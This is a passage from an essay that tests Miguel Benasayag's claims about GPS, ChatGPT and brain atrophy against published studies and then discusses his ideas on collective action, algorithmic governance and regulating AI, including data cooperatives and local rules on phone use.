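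He named no publication for the study or the repetitions, and a web search turned up none. His two accounts also differ, because one says the structure atrophied and the other says it never grew. The design, as he describes it, could not isolate the effect of GPS, because the groups worked in different cities and London requires its drivers to memorize the streets before they get a licence.

Published research on London drivers fits his earlier account better. In *Navigation-related structural change in the hippocampi of taxi drivers*, Maguire, Gadian and colleagues (2000) used scans to compare the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation, in 16 licensed taxi drivers and 50 other people. The back of the hippocampus was larger in the taxi drivers, and larger still in those with more years on the job, while a region nearer the front was smaller. To rule out the effects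 of driving itself, *London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (2006) compared 18 taxi drivers with 17 bus drivers, who have similar experience and stress but follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers again had more grey matter towards the back and less at the front.

Those comparisons could not show whether training enlarges the hippocampus or whether people with a large one become taxi drivers. To find out, Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire followed 79 trainees and 31 other people for three to four years (*Changes in London taxi drivers' brains driven by acquiring 'the Knowledge'*, Medical Xpress, 2011). The trainees were learning "the Knowledge", the layout of some 25,000 streets. Grey matter at the back of the hippocampus increased in the 39 who qualified, but not in those who failed or in the comparison group.

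This is good evidence that learning changes an adult brain, but it does not show that GPS shrinks one. *London taxi drivers* (Griesbauer, 2021) reports that trainees study maps systematically, travel chosen routes that overlap and picture places in their minds. Few other motorists ever did this, so most had no such growth to lose when GPS arrived. Scientific American's *Cache Cab* also raises the possibility that the growth may weaken drivers' other cognitive skills. In that case, someone who leaves navigation to a device might keep some capacity for other things, which is what Benasayag means by recycling.

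In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments and found worse spatial memory in those who had used GPS more. When they retested 13 of the drivers three years later, the heavier users had declined more steeply. This is the closest published support for Benasayag's claim, but the follow-up group was very small, the drivers chose for themselves how much to use GPS, and the tests measured memory rather than atrophy.

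Evidence on generative AI is more preliminary. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Connectivity between brain regions was weakest in the ChatGPT group. Eighteen people returned for another session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Their connectivity was still lower than that of people who had practised unaided. The researchers measured brain activity during a task over a few months, so they could not tell whether anything had atrophied. Benasayag told Liaudat that a child's brain becomes more complex when the child learns to work out a square root but not when the child presses a button. This example doesn't show atrophy either, because the child never had the skill, though failing to learn it is a real loss.

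The London results also weaken his claim that recycling needs a very long time. The adult trainees' brains changed measurably within four years, and every child who learns to read adapts their brain to writing in a few years, since nobody inherits literacy. Recycling is therefore slow for cultural rather than neural reasons. People need much longer to invent a worthwhile use for the freed capacity, as they did with literature, and to build schools that teach it.

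Benasayag's claim that atrophy is reversible is plausible for the same reason, but none of these studies tested it. Researchers could test it by asking habitual GPS users to navigate without it for a year and measuring their spatial memory before and after.

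## Collective action, resistance and the governing of AI

Benasayag says that people can recover the abilities they lose to machines, but only if they act. He does not expect a government or a party with a plan for society to do this for them. He argues for situated action, which starts from a concrete place and its conflicts rather than from a general programme or a centre of power.

### Acting without full control

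Benasayag told Liaudat that people direct and know only part of what they do. He said Europeans find this hard to accept because they have thought of themselves as masters of their acts since Descartes, whereas Africans, Chinese and Americans have always lived with this limit. This is a very broad generalization, and he gave no examples.

Benasayag gave a more concrete example in an interview with Yaccar (2023) about a book he wrote with Bastien Cany. Someone who drove from Buenos Aires to Córdoba in 1940, he said, was 90% going to Córdoba and 10% polluting and spoiling the landscape. Today the proportions are reversed. The percentages are only illustrative, but he uses them to show that a driver can have the same intention as in 1940 and take part in something very different. The example does not show that planning is useless, though, because a government could build a railway even if no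 driver can solve the problem alone.

Benasayag's model for acting without control comes from prison. One day, he told Yaccar, he learned that all the escape plans were over. The prisoners in his block then studied, protected each other and shared what they knew. None of this could free them or hurt the dictatorship, but only one man in the block went mad, and Benasayag thinks they were making an afterwards possible. But people outside prison usually have more options, so they have less reason to set aside larger plans.

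Benasayag also says that existing means making bets without knowing everything. During the pandemic he took the vaccine and his partner did not, and he said they both knew they were betting. But some bets have much better odds than others, and clinical trials had provided good evidence about this one. Anyone acting under uncertainty needs a way to tell good bets from bad ones, which Benasayag does not offer here.

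### What offices of power can still do

Benasayag told Liaudat that what people used to call places of power are now spaces of management, and that politics happens in grassroots conflicts. He thinks so partly because leaders delegate decisions to algorithms. He calls the result algorithmic governmentality, a term that builds on Michel Foucault's work on how authorities steer conduct.

According to Leduc's review of *La tyrannie des algorithmes*, algorithms already assist lawyers, doctors and financial markets. They can predict small pieces of people's behaviour with high probability by correlating fragments of their profiles, without anyone having to ask those people what they have decided. States that rely on such predictions manage society instead of governing it. Benasayag thinks democracy needs conflict, but managers treat conflict as a symptom to remove. In his view, a society that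 cannot tolerate conflict ends up in confrontations where each side sees the other as barbarians.

In *La condición antropológica del hombre algorítmico*, Gozalo Salellas reports that Benasayag contrasts the Winter Palace, which revolutionaries could storm in 1917, with the offices of Google or IBM. Gozalo Salellas adds Elon Musk's arrival at Twitter's headquarters as an example of who can conquer such a place today. The example weakens the idea that centres only manage, because Musk had bought the company and could change its rules for all its users.

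Benasayag is more convincing if he means that people in office seldom start a change. He told Yaccar that Argentines had obtained justice without defeating their enemy militarily, which he considers unique in the world. Relatives of the disappeared campaigned for decades from outside the state, but judges had to convict the officers. People in office may therefore be needed to complete what people at the base begin.

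### Against waiting for one great rupture

Liaudat asked Benasayag whether a different society could put digital technology to other uses, or whether it would need another kind of technology. Benasayag answered that he was wary of any messianism that expects everything new to come after a great turning point. He attributed this thinking to the French philosopher Alain Badiou, known for his theory of the event, and called it a Western and colonial trap. He accepted that the balance of forces may shift at some point, but he wanted people to develop new possibilities now and face the repression that these provoke.

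Benasayag told Liaudat that thinkers like Badiou focus on consciousness and centres, and he complained to Yaccar that Badiou and the Italian philosopher Antonio Negri still offer models that people are supposed to follow. The complaint about centres is not quite fair to Badiou, who has defended a politics at a distance from the state. Badiou also expects people to spend years working out the consequences of an event, not just to wait for one.

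In *Contre-offensive*, Benasayag and Cany (2024) reject the idea that emancipation means taking power. According to the publisher's description, they draw on land occupations in Latin America, popular assemblies in Argentina and the indigenous revolt in Chiapas, Mexico, without offering any of them as a model. The Zapatistas of Chiapas fit the argument well, since they have run their own schools and clinics for decades without taking over the Mexican state. Land occupiers fit it less well, because many eventually want legal title, which a state must grant.

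Benasayag thinks people can act together without already sharing an identity. He told Yaccar that merely being Argentine gives him nothing in common with other Argentines, and that people produce what they have in common by acting. On this view, parents, teachers and nurses could form a group around a dispute over software in a school or clinic, even if they agreed on little else.

In an earlier book, *Corpi viventi* ("Living bodies"), Benasayag and Cany criticize people who stop at indignation. Porta (2022), in *Miguel Benasayag e Bastien Cany*, quotes a passage in which they call this irresponsible, because an indignant person merely thinks that things ought to be different. Porta concludes from the book that awareness and elections are not enough, and that people have to experience new kinds of relations and solidarity.

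Benasayag gives talks in France about children and screens. He told Parera and colleagues that he and his collaborators tell their hosts they want these meetings to produce concrete, practical proposals, not to inform parents and teachers. He thinks information by itself just adds another opinion, whereas people who have understood something act differently.

When the interviewers suggested that people can also change for the worse, Benasayag agreed completely and gave racists as an example. He said the immediate problem is that something is crushing people's legs, and that they can discuss later whether to use their legs for walking or for kicking someone. This makes sense as a diagnosis, but communities cannot always put off that discussion. If the elders of a village restricted phones to stop young women from talking to outsiders, their action would be local and collective but still wrong.

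### Artists, a teenager and a village

Artists are Benasayag's simplest example of people who already use digital technology well. He told Liaudat that some artists who once worked in papier-mâché now use computers, which do not divert them because they are obsessed with what they are creating.

A French illustrator had just finished the drawings for a comic-book version of *Cerveau augmenté, homme diminué* when ChatGPT gained the ability to draw. Anyone could now ask for a sunset on Mars in the style of Delacroix and get four or five versions in thirty seconds. The illustrator went into a crisis and asked what was left for him. Benasayag suggested that he treat ChatGPT's output as one more raw material and never as the final product, which he described to Parera and colleagues as the beginning of an answer.

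The advice addresses how to work, but the illustrator may also have been worried about earning a living. If publishers are content with the thirty-second version, he can follow the advice perfectly and still have no commissions. He would then need allies, such as other illustrators who refuse the same terms.

Benasayag gives the same advice about the teenager who asks ChatGPT what to do about the girl next door, called Rosita in his conversation with Madrussan. The boy has no half-finished work to protect him from a bad suggestion, but he has his own feelings, and Rosita may react in ways that neither he nor the chatbot expects. He hands over the task if he sends her the chatbot's message unchanged, but he uses it as raw material if he thinks about whether it sounds like him and changes his mind when he sees her. Benasayag leaves teachers and parents to work out how to help him do this.

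The Guaraní village that limits its internet hours decided to do so as a group. Benasayag told Liaudat that the village was in Paraguay. He and Pennisi place it in Brazil, among the Mbya Guaraní of Kalipety in the Tenondé Porã territory in São Paulo, who allow mobile phones only at certain hours. These may be two villages or two versions of one story. In neither account does Benasayag explain who made the rule, how the villagers enforce it or whether the young people agree with it.

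Benasayag and Pennisi retell a story from Rodolfo Kusch about a community in Oruro, Bolivia. When outsiders offered its members a lorry to transport their produce, they spent a month exorcising it before making it part of their lives. Benasayag and Pennisi contrast this with the way people buy a smartphone, without ritual or alarm. They say they are not proposing a New Age revival. Whether or not one believes in exorcism, a month's delay would give a community time to discuss what the lorry is for.

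In these cases people have a purpose or a rule that does not come from the device. Benasayag and Pennisi call this subordinating the machine's possibilities to those of the situation. Some limits are also easier for a group, such as the village, to keep than for one person. If the teenager goes offline alone in the evening, he misses what his friends are saying, but he wouldn't if everyone he knows went offline too. This advantage of acting together is a reason for public rules as well as village ones.

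### What Benasayag says about governing AI

Benasayag has said little about regulation. He told Liaudat that the state has a duty to protect, and that the real dispute is whether it should protect people or the algorithmic economy. He blames the way algorithms are used today, not the algorithms themselves. He thinks this use serves the liberal right, which he says wants to deregulate everything, even biological cycles.

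Most of his examples concern children. In 2024 he mentioned rules in Norwegian schools and a French project to ban screens before the age of three, mobile phones before twelve and social networks before fifteen. He did not discuss how to enforce such limits. He also said that the first people to regulate digital technology were Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and developers, who for years have sent their children to screen-free schools where they learn Greek and Latin. He considers this utterly cynical. He named no families or schools, and wealthy parents' choices are weak evidence of what harms children.

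He also wants people to stop assuming that innovation is progress. He told Liaudat that people assumed this until the middle of the last century, and so found any technological innovation marvellous. When Liaudat asked whether he meant that each innovation should be evaluated from an environmental, political, social and ethical point of view, Benasayag agreed in one word. He did not say who would do the evaluating or what should happen to a technology that failed. The "red lights" he proposed in Paris in 2015 would at least give evaluators time to work.

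Other rules would fit his position, although he has not proposed them for AI:

- **Local consent.** A ministry would need a community's agreement before it put an AI system into the local school or clinic. This follows from his respect for the Guaraní village and for the Bolivian community that refused a water pump. It would require a fair way of deciding who speaks for the community.
- **A right to refuse a use.** A patient could insist on seeing a therapist in person, and a citizen could ask an official to decide a case without an algorithm. Since Benasayag thinks nobody can stay outside the digital world, the right would cover particular uses and not the technology as a whole.
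- **Plural systems.** Regions could build AI systems and judge them by their own standards. Benasayag told Liaudat that if schools in Patagonia and Berlin teach and evaluate the same things, the child in Patagonia loses. But he also thinks all digital systems divide up the world in the same way, so he might doubt that regional ones would differ enough.

These ideas are hard to reconcile with his statement to Yaccar that all thinking about the universal is colonialism. A national age limit applies to every child in the country, and a right to refuse is worth little if only some people have it. He could resolve this by letting the law set minimum protections while communities decide what to add. The Guaraní village could then keep its stricter hours, but no village could go below the legal minimum.

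### Can people invent another use from the inside?

Benasayag admits that people have to invent an alternative use of digital technology while it is colonizing them. He and Pennisi add to the difficulty by writing that the more freely the machine spreads, the more it colonizes, because its power to format people is immense. If the formatting were complete, nobody could tell a real alternative from another product of the formatting. The illustrator might believe he was transforming ChatGPT's pictures when they had already shaped his taste.

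Benasayag's reply has to be that the formatting is incomplete. This fits his description of thinking as the result of many forces, of which the machine is only one, however strong. The history of writing also supports it. The poets who used writing for more than keeping accounts had first learned to write, and Plato criticized writing in writing. They could change what people did with the technique while using it themselves.

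But recognizing an influence does not remove it. Benasayag told Parera and colleagues about a Hindu festival where the guests ate with their hands, covered in sauce. He thought this was a very good thing and still felt disgust. He concluded that only experience changes experience, and that people need encounters that give them some freedom to act. By that standard, a lesson about algorithms would change students less than a month of getting around without GPS.

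Old people can help with this, because they remember living without the devices. Benasayag told Yaccar that a society which discards lived experience and keeps only information becomes much weaker. Fewer people will have such memories each year, which is also a reason to start soon.

### Can local practice constrain the strongest companies?

A village can turn off its phones at night without affecting what an AI company trains or sells. People can also be harmed by systems they never use. A translator may lose work because a client has bought a translation program, and she cannot protect herself by using it more creatively.

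Benasayag and Pennisi write that action must be "inter-situational", linking struggles in different places, and they ask how to do this when the balance of forces in the world is so unfavourable. Benasayag told Yaccar that the local is not socially small, and Leduc reports that he wants solutions that are neither wholly local nor wholly global. None of this explains how linked groups would make a company stop doing something. Independence is difficult even for institutions across a continent, as Latam-GPT's developers started from Meta's model.

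Companies depend on particular places, and Benasayag could make more of this. He told Madrussan that algorithmic power seems immaterial but has very strong material consequences. A data centre needs land, electricity and usually a permit, and AI companies want schools, hospitals and ministries as customers. Residents and staff can constrain a company by successfully opposing a building or a contract. But the company may then build in the next town, unless the towns agree on terms or a government sets them for everyone. A neighbourhood assembly also cannot inspect a powerful model before its release, but officials with the legal power to demand access and stop a release could. This would protect people, though Benasayag might call it management.

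Benasayag told Madrussan that digital technology and neoliberalism are inseparable for now but need not remain so. He said that the world of Pinochet and Videla, the Chilean and Argentine dictators, was at least a possible world, whereas an entirely algorithmic world is objectively impossible. Even if he is right, people can do great damage while pursuing an impossible goal.

Griziotti (2026), in *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*, pays more attention to ownership. He asks who builds AI, in whose interests and within what power relations. In their introduction to the essay, the editors of Ill Will list the practical alternatives that it explores:

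- **Data cooperatives**, whose members pool their data and decide together who may use it.
- **Federated infrastructure**, in which different groups run their own connected servers, so that no single company controls the whole system.
- **Mesh networks**, in which devices pass messages to each other without a central provider.
- **Decolonial datasets**, which would presumably let communities decide what the data includes and how others may use it.

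These proposals offer concrete projects for situated action. With a mesh network, the Guaraní villagers could control their connection as well as its hours. A data cooperative could refuse to supply a developer with data, which would put more pressure on the company than a teenager's careful use of its chatbot. The pressure would still be modest, because the largest developers already have enormous amounts of data. The editors describe these experiments as "fragile, partial, interstitial" and concede that they might not add up to a full programme, but see a place for them within the revolts of Generation Z.

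The editors also mention Lavender, a system the Israeli military has reportedly used to identify people as targets. The people it identifies don't use the system, so they can't resist it by transgressing its intended use. Data cooperatives wouldn't protect them either. Their protection would have to come from law and from political pressure on the governments that buy and use these systems.

Griziotti rejects accounts that set humans and machines against each other as ready-made things. Benasayag partly agrees. He told Madrussan that the human being does not stand facing the machine, but he insists that humans and machines differ in kind. Griziotti and Benasayag could support the same cooperative without settling this. Benasayag would still ask its members which tasks they want to keep for themselves, because people can hand over their memory and judgement to a model they own just as easily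 as to ChatGPT. Shared ownership would let them make that decision together.
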